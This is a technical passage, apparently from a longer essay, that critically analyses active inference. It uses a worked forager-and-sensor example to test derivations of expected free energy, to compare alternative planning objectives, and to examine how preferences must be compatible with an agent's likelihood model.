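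| | Predicted by transitions | Believed under generalised free energy | Expected free energy | Generalised free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food near, plan a | 0.800 | 0.827 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| Food near, plan b | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.548 | 0.456 |

The forager still prefers plan a, but by a smaller margin. Its belief is more distorted for the plan with the less certain outcome, and this distortion is the beginning of optimistic inference.

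The distortion can also affect beliefs about the present. In Parr and Friston's account, a preference about a later outcome affects beliefs about every state from the current one to that outcome, because the transitions link neighbouring steps. Plans a and b don't shift the forager's belief about its current state, because the result of each plan doesn't depend on where the forager starts. A plan to stay put would shift that belief.

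Much of this optimism depends on a normalising constant. In the preprint of their paper, Parr and Friston divide the product of likelihood and preferences by Z, a sum over the possible observations in a given state. For the forager, Z is 0.74 near food and 0.26 far from it. They omit Z from the free energy along with the constants, although Z varies with the state. If Z were kept, the forager's belief under plan b would be 0.51, close to the 0.50 that the transitions predict. Two programs that implement "likelihood times preferences" can therefore produce beliefs that differ greatly in optimism, depending on whether they keep Z.

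Parr and Friston tested both versions in a simulated T-shaped maze. A reward was in either the left or the right arm, and the agent could not leave an arm after entering it. A cue at another location showed which arm to choose, and that arm gave the reward 90% of the time. Both agents went to the cue first and then to the reward. At the start, both expected to visit the cue next, but the agent using expected free energy expected to stay there afterwards, while the agent using generalised free energy expected to end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

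The optimistic forecast was better here, but the maze suits optimism because an agent that has read the cue will probably succeed. The simulation doesn't include a task where success is mostly luck.

Parr and Friston link the optimism to psychological accounts in which people pursue a goal only because they believe they will reach it. They write that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients if we didn't believe we would eat dinner. But a shopper only needs to believe that buying ingredients makes dinner more likely. Their own simulation also counts against the claim, because the agent without the optimistic forecast reached the reward too.

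### The crooked scientist

Parr and Friston say that the preference term in expected free energy makes the agent a "crooked scientist", who designs experiments to confirm what it already believes. The image comes from *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, in which Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) argue against the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's view that the brain works out the state of the world much as a scientist tests hypotheses. They reply that if the brain is a scientist, it has committed itself in advance to the theory that it is alive, and it manipulates the experiment until the result agrees. Someone who trips on the stairs could predict the fall perfectly and still break their neck, so the brain has to treat falling as very unlikely and try to restore balance.

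Their scientist also interprets the data with extreme bias. Parr and Friston leave this out, as do Mazzaglia and colleagues in their 2022 review, where the crooked scientist only looks for evidence that supports its biased hypothesis. The omission matters a lot to a designer, because an agent can be biased in the evidence it seeks and still interpret that evidence correctly. When a forager walks towards food in order to smell it, its sampling is biased, but the smell is still good evidence that food is near. A forager that reads "none" and believes 0.44 has misread the data.

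Bruineberg and colleagues would answer that perception exists to prepare useful actions, not to reconstruct the world accurately, though they grant that the state of the environment can be relevant. In one of their own examples, a person sinking in the sea with a weight tied to their feet should reach for a knife and cut the rope, which they can do only if they notice that they are sinking.

A crooked scientist must keep its favourite theory whatever the data. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a person with a temperature of 39.8 degrees who came to expect that temperature would not survive for long. If the preferences are written into the prior over states, however, an ordinary learning rule will revise them like any other belief. A forager that rarely found food would gradually come to "prefer" being far from it.

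### A truthful model and a biased copy

Millidge and colleagues ask how an agent could infer states and predict complicated dynamics if its only model were biased. Their solution is to have two models. The agent learns an ordinary model from experience and uses it both to interpret the present and to forecast the results of its plans. For planning it also makes a temporary copy and biases that:

P̃(o,s) = P̃(o|s) P̃(s).

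Both the likelihood and the prior in the biased copy of the generative model can favour good outcomes. The agent then chooses the plan whose forecast is closest to this copy. Millidge and colleagues call this objective the free energy of the expected future. They contrast it with generalised free energy, which uses a single model with an ordinary likelihood, an ordinary prior and an extra preference term.

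*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts truthful and biased models as ways of encoding goals. A truthful model generates the likely results of given actions, good or bad, and the goal comes from outside the model. In this account, active inference uses a biased model, which directly generates a sequence of observations that ends at the goal. The agent then infers suitable actions from that sequence. With only the biased model, the forager could imagine finding food but could not work out how likely a particular plan was to fail.

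The copy has to be temporary. If the agent kept it and used it to interpret readings, the forager would be back at 0.4375. If the agent trained the copy on new data, the copy would gradually become more accurate and the preferences written into it would weaken.

### When the biased model is just a target

If an agent uses a biased model only to score plans, and never to infer states, the preferences in that model are equivalent to a target distribution. For example, *Contrastive Active Inference* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt, 2021) defines a "biased generative model" as p(a) p(s|o) p̃(o), where a is an action and p̃(o) describes the preferred outcomes. The agent learns its dynamics and infers its states from images by minimising an upper bound on variational free energy, which trains it to match each state with the right image instead of reconstructing the image. This bound does not include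 p̃(o), which the agent uses only when it trains its behaviour on imagined futures.

Millidge and colleagues write that their proposal can likewise be described either as two generative models or as one unbiased model and a simple density over desired states and observations. Which description is right may matter to a neuroscientist looking for two models in a brain, but it makes no difference in an artificial agent as long as no belief depends on the biased part.

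Changing the preferences while keeping the readings and the plan fixed will reveal any such dependence. If neither the belief about the present state nor the forecast changes, the biased model is a target. The forager fails this test in three cases. Its belief about the present state rises from 0.10 to 0.44 when preferences replace its prior, and from 0.10 to 0.24 when it infers the present together with a preferred future reading. Under generalised free energy, its forecast for plan b rises from 0.50 to 0.66.

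| Formulation | How to recognise it | What is biased | When the bias is active | Does perception use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased state prior | P(o\|s) P̃(s) | The prior over states | When scoring plans; in some controllers, at every step | Yes, if it replaces the ordinary prior |
| Biased observation marginal | P(s\|o) P̃(o) | How often each observation occurs | When scoring plans | No, the posterior is ordinary |
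| Preference factor | P(o\|s) P(s) P̂(o), which does not sum to one | The product, while each original factor stays ordinary | At the steps where the designer adds the factor | Only if the agent infers the present jointly with future factors, or a factor applies to the present state |
| Generalised free energy | P(o\|s) P(s) P̃(o) as one model, with P̃(o) flat for the past | Beliefs about future observations and states | At future steps | Not for the current reading, but later preferences can reach the present through the transitions |
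| Truthful model plus biased copy | P(o,s) alongside a separate P̃(o\|s) P̃(s) | Only the copy | When scoring plans | No |

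## Checking whether expected free energy follows from free energy minimisation

Wherever a designer puts the preferences, the agent still needs a rule for scoring its plans. Expected free energy is one such rule, and it looks so much like variational free energy that it may seem to follow from minimising it. If it did, any agent that minimised free energy would have to value information gain. Otherwise, rewarding information gain is a design choice, which the designer has to judge by the behaviour it produces.

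### The original argument

Friston and co-authors gave the usual argument in 2015, and Parr and Friston repeated it in 2019. As Millidge and colleagues reconstruct it, the argument starts with an agent that minimises free energy and chooses plans according to its prior beliefs about what it will do. This agent must expect its plans to minimise free energy in the future. Otherwise it would choose plans that led to high free energy, which contradicts the premise that it minimises free energy. Since it doesn't know its future observations, it has to use an expected value.

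The literature calls this argument a reductio ad absurdum, though a footnote in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* describes it as closer to an induction from what the agent does now to what it will do later. The argument doesn't produce a formula. It supports expected free energy only if expected free energy is the free energy of the future. Millidge and colleagues say the literature assumes this without proof.

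Free energy also depends on a model, and the choice of model matters a great deal for future readings. If the forager used its ordinary model and inferred states exactly, the average free energy of its future readings would be the entropy of the readings it predicts. This entropy is 0.573 for plan a, 0.693 for plan b and 0.325 for plan c, which is certain to lead to food. But a plan certain to end far from food would also score 0.325, because the sensor would return "none" 90% of the time. This forager would therefore favour plans with predictable readings, whether or not they led to food.

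The argument therefore needs a biased model, P̃(o,s), from the start. The surprise of a future reading is then −ln P̃(o), which measures how unwelcome the reading is. Minimising free energy cannot be the source of the agent's goal, because the biased model already contains that goal.

### The free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues set two conditions that a free energy of the future should meet, both based on what makes variational free energy useful. It should be a divergence between a posterior belief and the generative model, so that minimising it improves the belief. It should also be an upper bound on expected surprise, because the theory holds that all self-organising systems minimise surprise.

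Their candidate, the free energy of the future, takes the formula for variational free energy, conditions it on a plan and averages it over the forecast:

FEF(u) = E_Q[ln Q(s|o,u) − ln P̃(o,s)].

They note that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had proposed an equivalent quantity in 2018, under the name "predicted free energy". The formula for expected free energy is almost the same:

G(u) = E_Q[ln Q(s|u) − ln P̃(o,s)].

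The free energy of the future contains the belief the agent will hold after the reading, while expected free energy contains the belief it holds before. The average difference between the logarithms of these beliefs is the information gain, so

G(u) = FEF(u) − information gain.

Millidge and colleagues conclude that expected free energy rewards exploration by construction. The reward comes from replacing the posterior with the prediction, not from extending free energy into the future.

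The bounds follow from the same formulas. For any single reading, variational free energy is the surprise plus the divergence between the agent's belief and the model's posterior. Averaged over the forecast, this gives

FEF(u) = −E_Q[ln P̃(o)] + E_Q[KL[Q(s|o,u) ‖ P̃(s|o)]].

The divergence cannot be negative, so the free energy of the future never falls below the expected surprise. Expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. When inference is exact and the biased model keeps the ordinary posterior, the divergence is zero, so expected free energy cannot exceed the expected surprise. With preferences of (0.8, 0.2) over readings, plan a's expected surprise and free energy of the future are both 0.584, and its expected free energy is 0.336.

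Lowering an upper bound on surprise lowers the highest value the surprise could take, but lowering a lower bound does not limit how high the surprise can be, and can move the score further from the surprise. For example, the forager chooses plan a over the certain meal of plan c, accepting an expected surprise of 0.584 instead of 0.362 in exchange for information.

Poor inference can reverse the bound. If the forager ignored its readings and always kept its predicted belief, it would gain no information, and its average error under plan a would be 0.315. Expected free energy would then be 0.898, well above the expected surprise. (Some sums look off by 0.001 because of rounding.) Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, because inference reduces the error while the agent seeks out information. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* adds that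 expected free energy and expected surprise are equal once the agent has no inference error and nothing left to learn. An agent might therefore accept more surprise now to have less later. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical defence, but note that people defend ad hoc exploration bonuses the same way.

### Attempts to repair the derivation

Millidge and colleagues also examine several attempts to derive expected free energy as a proper bound. One replaces the posterior with the predicted belief when deriving the bound on surprise. This puts the right expression inside the average, but the average is taken as if states and readings were independent. Getting from there to expected free energy requires assuming either that they are independent or that the posterior equals the predicted belief.

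Both assumptions remove the information gain that the derivation was supposed to explain. Under plan a, the forager's belief in nearby food should rise from 0.8 to 0.973 after a smell and fall to 0.308 after "none". If the posterior equalled the prediction, the belief would stay at 0.8 after either reading, and the information gain would drop from 0.248 to zero. A proof in Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis relies on the same assumption. Millidge and colleagues think the assumption may be defensible in continuous time, once inference has reached equilibrium, but not in discrete time.

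Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, finds the same fault. The standard derivation, Kenny shows, uses two approximations: that the future posterior equals the predicted belief, and that the model's joint probability equals the agent's posterior times the preferences over observations. Together they make states and observations independent. Without either approximation, and with the ordinary likelihood, the expected value of variational free energy is

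KL[Q(s|u) ‖ P̃(s)] + H[Q(o|u)],

the risk over states plus the entropy of the predicted readings. For plan a, with state preferences of (0.875, 0.125), this is 0.022 + 0.573 = 0.595. It is the free energy of the future again, this time for a model with a biased prior over states.

Kenny then drops the entropy and keeps the divergence, because standard variational updates are guaranteed to reduce a divergence at every step but not to reduce expected free energy, however it is defined. The drawback is that the agent uses one model both to interpret its observations and to guide its actions, so the objective does not separate the agent's expectations from its preferences.

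### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues wanted an objective that rewarded information and also had a clear derivation. Their free energy of the expected future is the divergence between the truthful model's forecast and the biased copy:

FEEF(u) = KL[Q(o,s|u) ‖ P̃(o,s)].

To find its information term, they split the forecast into the likelihood and the predicted states, and the biased model into the preferences over readings and the agent's posterior. The result is

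FEEF(u) = E_Q[KL[P(o|s) ‖ P̃(o)]] − information gain.

The last term is the same as in expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues infer that agents using the two objectives "will necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour", meaning that they will seek information in the same way. They also claim that the free energy of the future has the opposite effect, so that an agent minimising it explores as little as possible. There the information gain appears with a plus sign:

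FEF(u) = −E_Q[ln P̃(o|s)] + information gain.

Both claims can be checked with a plan from which the forager learns nothing. Plan e leads to a spot where the chance of food is 0.8, as under plan a. But a steady wind there carries smells from elsewhere, so the sensor detects a smell 74% of the time whether or not food is near. Plans a and e therefore have the same predicted distribution of readings, (0.74, 0.26), but only plan a's readings give information about whether food is near. An objective that rewards information should give plan a the lower score, and one that discourages exploration should favour plan e.

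The answer depends on the biased model as well as the objective. The table gives scores for three models, with plan a's score first in each cell.

| Biased model | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred readings times the ordinary posterior, T(o) Q(s\|o,u) | 0.336, 0.584 | 0.584, 0.584 | 0.011, 0.011 |
| Preferred readings as the likelihood in every state, times the predicted states, T(o) Q(s\|u) | 0.584, 0.584 | 0.832, 0.584 | 0.258, 0.011 |
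| Ordinary likelihood times preferred states, P(o\|s) T(s) | 0.347, 0.595 | 0.595, 0.595 | 0.022, 0.022 |

With the first and third models, the free energy of the future gives plans a and e the same score, so it neither rewards information nor discourages exploration. It penalises the informative plan only with the second model, because that model's target says the forager wants a smell 80% of the time in every state. This means the forager wants readings that reveal nothing about food, and a working sensor violates that preference.

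Millidge and colleagues get opposite signs for the information gain because they factorise the biased model differently in the two formulas. They use a biased likelihood and the predicted states for the free energy of the future (second row), but biased readings and the posterior for expected free energy (first row). Within any one row, the two objectives differ by the information gain, which is 0.248 for plan a and zero for plan e. But under the second model, expected free energy neither rewards nor penalises information gain, so there is no row where one objective encourages exploration and the other discourages it.

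A plus sign in front of the information gain therefore does not prove that an agent avoids information. With the first model, the free energy of the future for plan a can also be written as 0.336 + 0.248, where 0.248 is the information gain. The 0.336 is lower than the expected surprise by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Similarly, in perception, a reading that changes a belief adds complexity but increases accuracy by more.

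Their main conclusion holds in this test. A proper bound on expected surprise gives an agent no extra reason to learn, and expected free energy adds one by subtracting the information gain. The stronger claim, that the free energy of the future suppresses exploration, is true only for certain targets.

The claim about the free energy of the expected future fares worse. In no row does this objective favour the informative plan, and with the second model it favours the uninformative one. Comparing the formulas shows why:

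FEEF(u) = FEF(u) − H[Q(o|u)].

The free energy of the expected future rewards the entropy of the predicted readings, which is the information gain plus the ambiguity. Under plan a, the entropy of 0.573 consists of 0.248 in information gain and 0.325 in ambiguity. Under plan e, all of the entropy is ambiguity. Expected free energy rewards only the information gain, so it always exceeds the free energy of the expected future by the ambiguity.

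Millidge and colleagues describe the extra term as another source of exploration, because it draws the agent to states where readings are uncertain. But the uncertainty may be pure noise. A forager using this objective would rate a faulty sensor as highly as a working one if both gave readings with the same frequencies. The two objectives are guaranteed to rank plans identically only when every plan has the same ambiguity. Plans a and b do, and plan a leads by 0.212 on both objectives.

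Another argument for the free energy of the expected future is that it becomes variational free energy once the reading is known, so the same objective can be used for perception and planning. Expected free energy doesn't do this. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could therefore argue that the free energy principle requires their objective. But the free energy of the future also becomes variational free energy, because a known reading has no entropy. The free energy of the expected future also fails their second condition, because it is not an upper bound on surprise. For plan a, it is 0.011, while the expected surprise is 0.584. They base their objective on the divergence between predicted and desired futures, which is a sensible aim for an agent but a new assumption that doesn't follow from free energy minimisation.

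Using one objective for both tasks also brings back the problem of biased perception, because the resulting variational free energy is that of the biased model. Millidge and colleagues assume that the biased likelihood equals the ordinary one for the present reading, since an agent can't usefully wish the present to be different. Any bias in the prior over states remains, so the forager could still misread "none" as it did with a biased state prior.

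### Assuming that the agent reaches its preferred states

The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives expected free energy differently. According to Champion and colleagues, the derivation assumes that at some future step the agent's predicted states match its preferred states, Q(s|u) = T(s), and obtains the risk over states plus the ambiguity. This gives a reason to include the ambiguity without calling expected free energy a free energy of the future.

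The premise describes an agent that gets what it wants, which minimising variational free energy does not guarantee. For the forager, the premise holds exactly for a plan that leads to food with probability 0.875, but it is false for plan b, which leads to food with probability 0.5.

Champion and colleagues accept the derivation but point out that it justifies only G_s, the score with risk over states. Under their assumptions, G_s is an upper bound on G_o, the score with risk over observations, and an argument for minimising G_s is not an argument for using G_o. If a designer instead defines expected free energy as G_s, G_o is a lower bound on it, and minimising a lower bound doesn't minimise the quantity it bounds. The two scores rank the forager's plans c and d in opposite orders, and the textbook's derivation supports only the choice of d, the plan G_s favours.

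| Definition of expected free energy | Has a derivation? | Which of the four formulas follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Yes, from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states | Two: itself, and expected energy minus entropy |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | No | All four, two of them only as upper bounds |

Champion and colleagues first reported this in 2024, and in the later version of their paper they still find no rigorous justification for the second definition. That definition includes the familiar split into expected preference and information gain. It is also what an agent computes if its designer writes preferences over observations into C and adds the ambiguity. The most convenient form of expected free energy therefore lacks a rigorous derivation, and the case for it rests on its terms seeming reasonable.

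### Deriving the score from physics

Another group of defences starts from statistical physics. One version considers a system in a steady state, where the probability of finding it in each condition no longer changes. These probabilities serve as the preferences because they describe where the system tends to be. Millidge and colleagues mention this route only in a footnote. They say it derives expected free energy as a special case of another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, so the question becomes why an agent should minimise that.

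The more recent version assigns probabilities to whole paths through time. The most probable path is the one with the least "action", a quantity from physics that is summed along the path. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston and colleagues, 2022; published in *Physics Reports* in 2023) presents expected free energy as a way to identify the most likely path of an autonomous system, one whose own states help to determine where it goes. On this view, the agent's preferences describe the kind of system it is, and such a system would probably follow a plan with low expected free energy.

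Champion and colleagues examine the conditions for this result, which are that random fluctuations are negligible and sensing is almost free of uncertainty. In a discrete model, each state must produce its own observation with certainty, which makes A a permutation matrix. This is the perfect sensor, for which the ambiguity is zero and all four formulas agree. They accept this as a link between variational and expected free energy in well-behaved systems, but say that it leaves open the general case, where observations are uncertain.

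The forager's sensor is wrong one time in ten, so the condition doesn't hold for it. The derivation works only when the sensor is perfect. Expected free energy and the free energy of the expected future are then the same for every plan, because they differ only by the ambiguity, which is zero. The derivation therefore gives no reason to prefer one objective over the other when the sensor is noisy.

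Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant in the systems they describe. They say, in a passage that Champion and colleagues quote, that applications keep the term so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations and therefore behaves like a system without random fluctuations. It is reasonable to want this from an agent, but it is an extra requirement.

The defenders' position has also shifted. Champion and colleagues write that researchers, including Friston and his co-authors in the 2023 paper, now recognise that variational and expected free energy are very different quantities. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) argues that nobody can therefore claim that an agent minimising expected free energy also minimises its variational free energy, unless someone establishes a relationship between the two.

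### Expected free energy as a prior over plans

In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (December 2025), Friston and colleagues trace the form of expected free energy to the path-based version of the theory. Within the agent, expected free energy sets the prior over plans, and minimising variational free energy makes the agent's beliefs about its plans match this prior.

This makes the scheme consistent, but it doesn't single out expected free energy. When the forager has no other information about whether it will follow plan a or plan b, the belief with the lowest variational free energy puts the probability of plan a at 0.553 if the prior uses expected free energy, and at 0.582 if the prior uses the free energy of the future with the first biased model. The forager minimises variational free energy perfectly in both cases, and only the prior its designer gave it differs.

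Some recent work adds more to the model than a prior over plans. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* recovers expected free energy plus a complexity term by adding epistemic priors that reward information gathering. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that proper planning needs a further correction.

### Judging the score by the behaviour it produces

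In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) takes expected free energy as given rather than trying to derive it. Wei observes that the most widely accepted reasons for using it are still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to variational free energy. Wei then asks how much reward an agent loses by using it, compared with the Bayes-optimal policy, which collects the most reward possible given what the agent knows and takes into account everything it may learn on the way.

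The Bayes-optimal policy has no separate term for information, but still explores when exploring leads to more reward. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the forager can first check a scent trail that points to the correct side nine times out of ten. A forager that checks and then follows the trail finds food with probability 0.9. But a forager that compares only fixed plans, such as "check, then go left", has no reason to check, because the side it goes to doesn't depend on what the trail shows, and it expects to find food with probability 0.5 whether it checks or not.

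Wei finds that standard active inference plans in this way, as if the agent could not update its beliefs from future observations. The information gain partly compensates for this. In the example, the information gain is 0.368, which gives the forager a reason to check the trail. After checking, it can plan again and go to the right side. Wei proves a bound on the remaining loss of reward and concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy by adding a value for information.

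The drawback of this approximation is that the bonus doesn't depend on whether the information is useful. If the forager's model includes a beetle that is equally likely to be under a stone or not, a look that is right nine times out of ten also gets a bonus of 0.368, even if beetles have nothing to do with food. Under the Bayes-optimal policy, that look would have no value. Wei warns that the information term can distract an agent from collecting reward. A designer can reduce this risk by strengthening the preferences, which gives the information gain less relative weight.

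*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) studies the case where preferences become infinitely sharp. If the agent also knows the transitions and infers states exactly, minimising expected free energy maximises reward one step ahead, but not further. Longer tasks need a recursive version, called sophisticated inference, which accounts for how the agent will update its beliefs and choose again after each observation. The scent trail is such a task, since the benefit of checking comes only at the next step.

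These results make expected free energy one reasonable objective among several. Millidge and colleagues don't object to using it, but encourage researchers to try others too. They cite a 2018 proposal by Martin Biehl and co-authors to give active inference agents other intrinsic motivations, and mention empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. A designer can replace the objective to change how the agent values information without changing what it believes, because in all three objectives compared above, the forecast can come from the truthful model and the preferences from the biased one.

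## Checking that preferences are compatible with the model

Preferences stored separately from the model may still depend on it. The step from risk over observations to risk over states assumes that the target distribution has the same likelihood as the model, T(o|s) = P(o|s). This assumption, called the likelihood constraint, limits which observations the agent can prefer. A second assumption, common in older derivations, prevents the agent from preferring anything other than what it already believes.

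### The preferences a sensor allows

Under the likelihood constraint, the preferred probability of an observation is a sum over states:

T(o) = Σ P(o|s) T(s), or in matrix form, T(o) = A T(s).

Going from states to observations always works. The result is a weighted average of A's columns, and each column is itself a probability distribution. Going the other way can fail, as Champion and colleagues show with a sensor that is right only six times out of ten. Its A matrix has 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.4 off it, and the designer wants the observations to have probabilities (0.8, 0.2). The state preferences (x, y) then have to satisfy

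0.6x + 0.4y = 0.8

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.2.

Because A is invertible, the only solution is x = 2, y = −1. These numbers sum to one, but they are not probabilities, since y is negative. Rescaling them doesn't help, because no other pair gives (0.8, 0.2). With this sensor, even an agent certain to be in the first state would get the first observation only 60% of the time, so no mixture of states can produce it 80% of the time.

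Champion and colleagues also describe the problem geometrically. All pairs of probabilities that sum to one lie on a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Multiplying by A maps this segment onto a shorter one, whose ends are A's two columns, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The valid preferences are the points on the shorter segment, so the preferred probability of the first observation must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

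The forager's sensor is better, and its preferred probability of a smell can lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Its usual preference of 0.8 is valid. The sharper preference of 0.99, which made it take the certain meal of plan c, is invalid because it would require state preferences of (1.1125, −0.1125). A designer who wants the forager to choose the certain meal and needs both kinds of preference can set the state preferences first. State preferences of (0.99, 0.01) imply observation preferences of (0.892, 0.108). Plan c then beats plan a, with scores of 0.325 against 0.415 when risk is over observations and 0.335 against 0.754 when risk is over states.

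The same preference over observations also implies different preferences over states as the sensor changes.

| How often the sensor is right | Valid preferences for a smell | Preference for "food near" implied by T(smell) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 (impossible) |
| 80% | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.875 |
| 100% | 0 to 1 | 0.8 |

This matters for an agent that learns its likelihood. Suppose it starts with a vague A matrix like the one in the counterexample and ends with the forager's. At first, its preference for smells, fixed at 0.8, has no equivalent over states. When the sensor accuracy in its model reaches 80%, the equivalent is a hard goal of always being near food, and the goal softens as the modelled accuracy rises further. T(o) stays the same throughout, but what it implies about states changes with the agent's beliefs about its sensor. Champion and colleagues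 raise, but leave open, the related question of whether the preferences an agent learns will be compatible with the likelihood.

### More states than observations

Many models have more hidden states than observations, so A has no inverse. The valid preferences over observations are still all the weighted averages of A's columns, but several preferences over states can produce the same preference over observations.

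Suppose the forager has a third state, the swamp, where the sensor is right only half the time, so a smell has probability 0.5. The valid range is still 0.1 to 0.9, because the swamp's column lies between the other two. For observation preferences of (0.8, 0.2), the state preferences for near, far and swamp can be (0.875, 0.125, 0), (0.75, 0, 0.25) or anything on the line between them. Plan a has a state score of 0.347 with the first of these and 0.545 with the midpoint, (0.8125, 0.0625, 0.125). The observation preferences don't determine which score is right, so the designer has to choose.

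Linear programming is the right tool here because it can search for a solution whose probabilities are all non-negative. The pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute when a matrix has no inverse, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares and ignores that requirement. In this example it gives (0.708, −0.042, 0.333), which is invalid because the second entry is negative, even though valid answers exist. *The space of compatible full conditionals is a unimodular toric variety*, a paper on the algebra of such problems, also treats the existence of a joint distribution with given conditionals and marginals as a feasibility question for a linear program.

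When a model has fewer states than observations, most preferences over observations are incompatible with it. Suppose a forager's sensor distinguishes a strong smell, a faint smell and no smell, with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) near food and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) far from it. If the designer sets the preference for no smell at 0.2, the likelihood fixes the preferences for strong and faint smells at 0.53 and 0.27. A preference for strong smells 70% of the time and faint ones 10% of the time therefore can't be expressed as a preference over the two states.

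Champion and colleagues conclude that an agent with both kinds of preference can have arbitrary preferences over observations only if A is a permutation matrix (a perfect sensor). That is correct for a square A. If there are more states than observations, the condition is weaker, and each observation needs at least one state that always produces it. If the forager's sensor were perfect outside the swamp, any preference over smells would be valid, however noisy the sensor was in the swamp.

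### How preferences collapse into beliefs

The likelihood constraint narrows the choice of preferences. Adding the posterior constraint, T(s|o) = P(s|o), usually removes the choice altogether. Under this constraint, the target and the ordinary model agree on what each observation indicates about the state. Both assumptions sound harmless, since neither mentions how much the agent wants anything. Champion and colleagues prove that together they force the preferred distribution over states to equal the prior belief:

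1. Bayes' rule for the ordinary model gives P(s|o) = P(o|s) P(s) / P(o).
2. Bayes' rule for the target, with the shared likelihood, gives T(s|o) = P(o|s) T(s) / T(o).
3. The posterior constraint makes the two left sides equal, so P(o|s) P(s) / P(o) = P(o|s) T(s) / T(o).
4. Cancelling P(o|s) leaves P(s) / P(o) = T(s) / T(o).
5. For any one observation, P(o) / T(o) is a single number, so P(s) is the same multiple of T(s) in every state.
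6. Both distributions sum to one, so the multiple is one and P(s) = T(s).

The preferred observations then equal the model evidence too, since both come from multiplying the same state distribution by A.

The forager's preferences do not meet both constraints. Step 4 requires the ratio of preference to belief to be the same for every state and every observation. With a prior of (0.5, 0.5) and state preferences of (0.875, 0.125), the ratio is 1.75 for food near, 0.25 for food far, 1.6 for a smell and 0.4 for no smell.

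If a designer set both distributions to (0.5, 0.5), the equality would soon fail. After the reading "none", a forager that stays put begins the next step with a prior of (0.1, 0.9). To keep both constraints, it would have to prefer being far from food because it has just learned that food is probably far away. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Champion and colleagues point out more generally that preferences usually stay constant during a run, while the model evidence changes with each observation.

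Either constraint can be satisfied alone. In the counterexample, suppose the prior is (0.5, 0.5) and the designer keeps the ordinary posterior but not the likelihood. A target with observation preferences of (0.8, 0.2) then exists, with state preferences of (0.56, 0.44). However, the target contains a false sensor model, which gives the first observation a probability of 0.857 in the first state and 0.727 in the second, instead of 0.6 and 0.4. This is the biased marginal that Tschantz and colleagues used. It allows any preference over observations, but the conversion to risk over states no longer works because it requires the likelihoods to match.

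### Where the cancellation fails

Step 4 divides by P(o|s), which is valid only if P(o|s) is not zero, a condition Champion and colleagues don't state. If a state never produces an observation, both sides of step 3 are zero for that pair, so the equation holds for any prior and preference.

With a perfect sensor, a smell always means that food is near and "none" always means that it is far, regardless of the prior. The proposition is false for this sensor, because a forager with a prior of (0.5, 0.5) and state preferences of (0.875, 0.125) has the same likelihood and the same posterior under both distributions, even though its preferences differ from its beliefs.

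The exact condition depends on which states can produce which observations. Call a state and an observation linked if the state can produce the observation. Assuming the prior rules out no state, Step 4 holds for every linked pair, so the ratio of preference to belief is the same for all states and observations connected by a chain of links. If everything is connected, the ratio is one everywhere and the collapse is complete. One observation that every state can produce is enough to connect all the states and the observations they produce.

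Models whose states split into separate groups fall in between. Preferences can divide probability freely between the groups, but within each group they must be proportional to the prior. Suppose the forager lives among forest and meadow, always sees which it is in, and smells food with its usual noisy sensor. It can be near food or far from it in either place, which gives four states, each with a prior of 0.25. State preferences of 0.45 for each forest state and 0.05 for each meadow state satisfy both constraints. This forager can prefer the forest to the meadow, but within the forest it cannot prefer being near food to being far from it.

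Statisticians studied this problem long before active inference. According to *On compatibility/incompatibility of two discrete probability distributions* (2019), Patil showed in 1965 that the conditional distributions of X given Y and of Y given X uniquely determine the joint distribution under a mild regularity condition. The likelihood and the posterior are such a pair, so two models that share both can differ only if some probabilities are zero. *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) describes how the conditionals fix the ratio of two outcomes' joint probabilities when a path connects those outcomes.

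That paper also distinguishes strong from weak compatibility, which matters for hard goals. If the forager wanted only forest, its target would give every meadow reading a probability of zero, and the target's posterior for those readings would be undefined. Only strong compatibility still constrains the posterior there. A program that computes the target's posterior by division will return an error or a "not a number" value for those readings.

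The proof still applies to an almost perfect sensor, but the violation is small. If the sensor is right 999 times in 1,000, the ordinary belief that food is nearby after a reading of "none" is 0.001, and the target's posterior is 0.007. A derivation that treats these as equal is only slightly wrong. For the forager's real sensor, the two values are 0.10 and 0.4375.

### Derivations that made both assumptions

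Parr and Friston (2019) derive the expected free energy by splitting P(o,s) into P(s|o) and P(o), and treat P(o) as the preferences. Champion and colleagues consider two readings of this derivation. If P(o,s) is the ordinary model, the preferences must equal the model evidence at every future step. If P(o,s) already contains the preferences, P(s|o) is the target's posterior, and replacing it with the ordinary posterior imposes the posterior constraint in addition to the likelihood constraint.

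The next step in that derivation applies Bayes' theorem across different distributions. To get from information gain to risk and ambiguity, Parr and Friston write

P(s|o) / Q(s|u) = Q(o|s,u) / Q(o|u).

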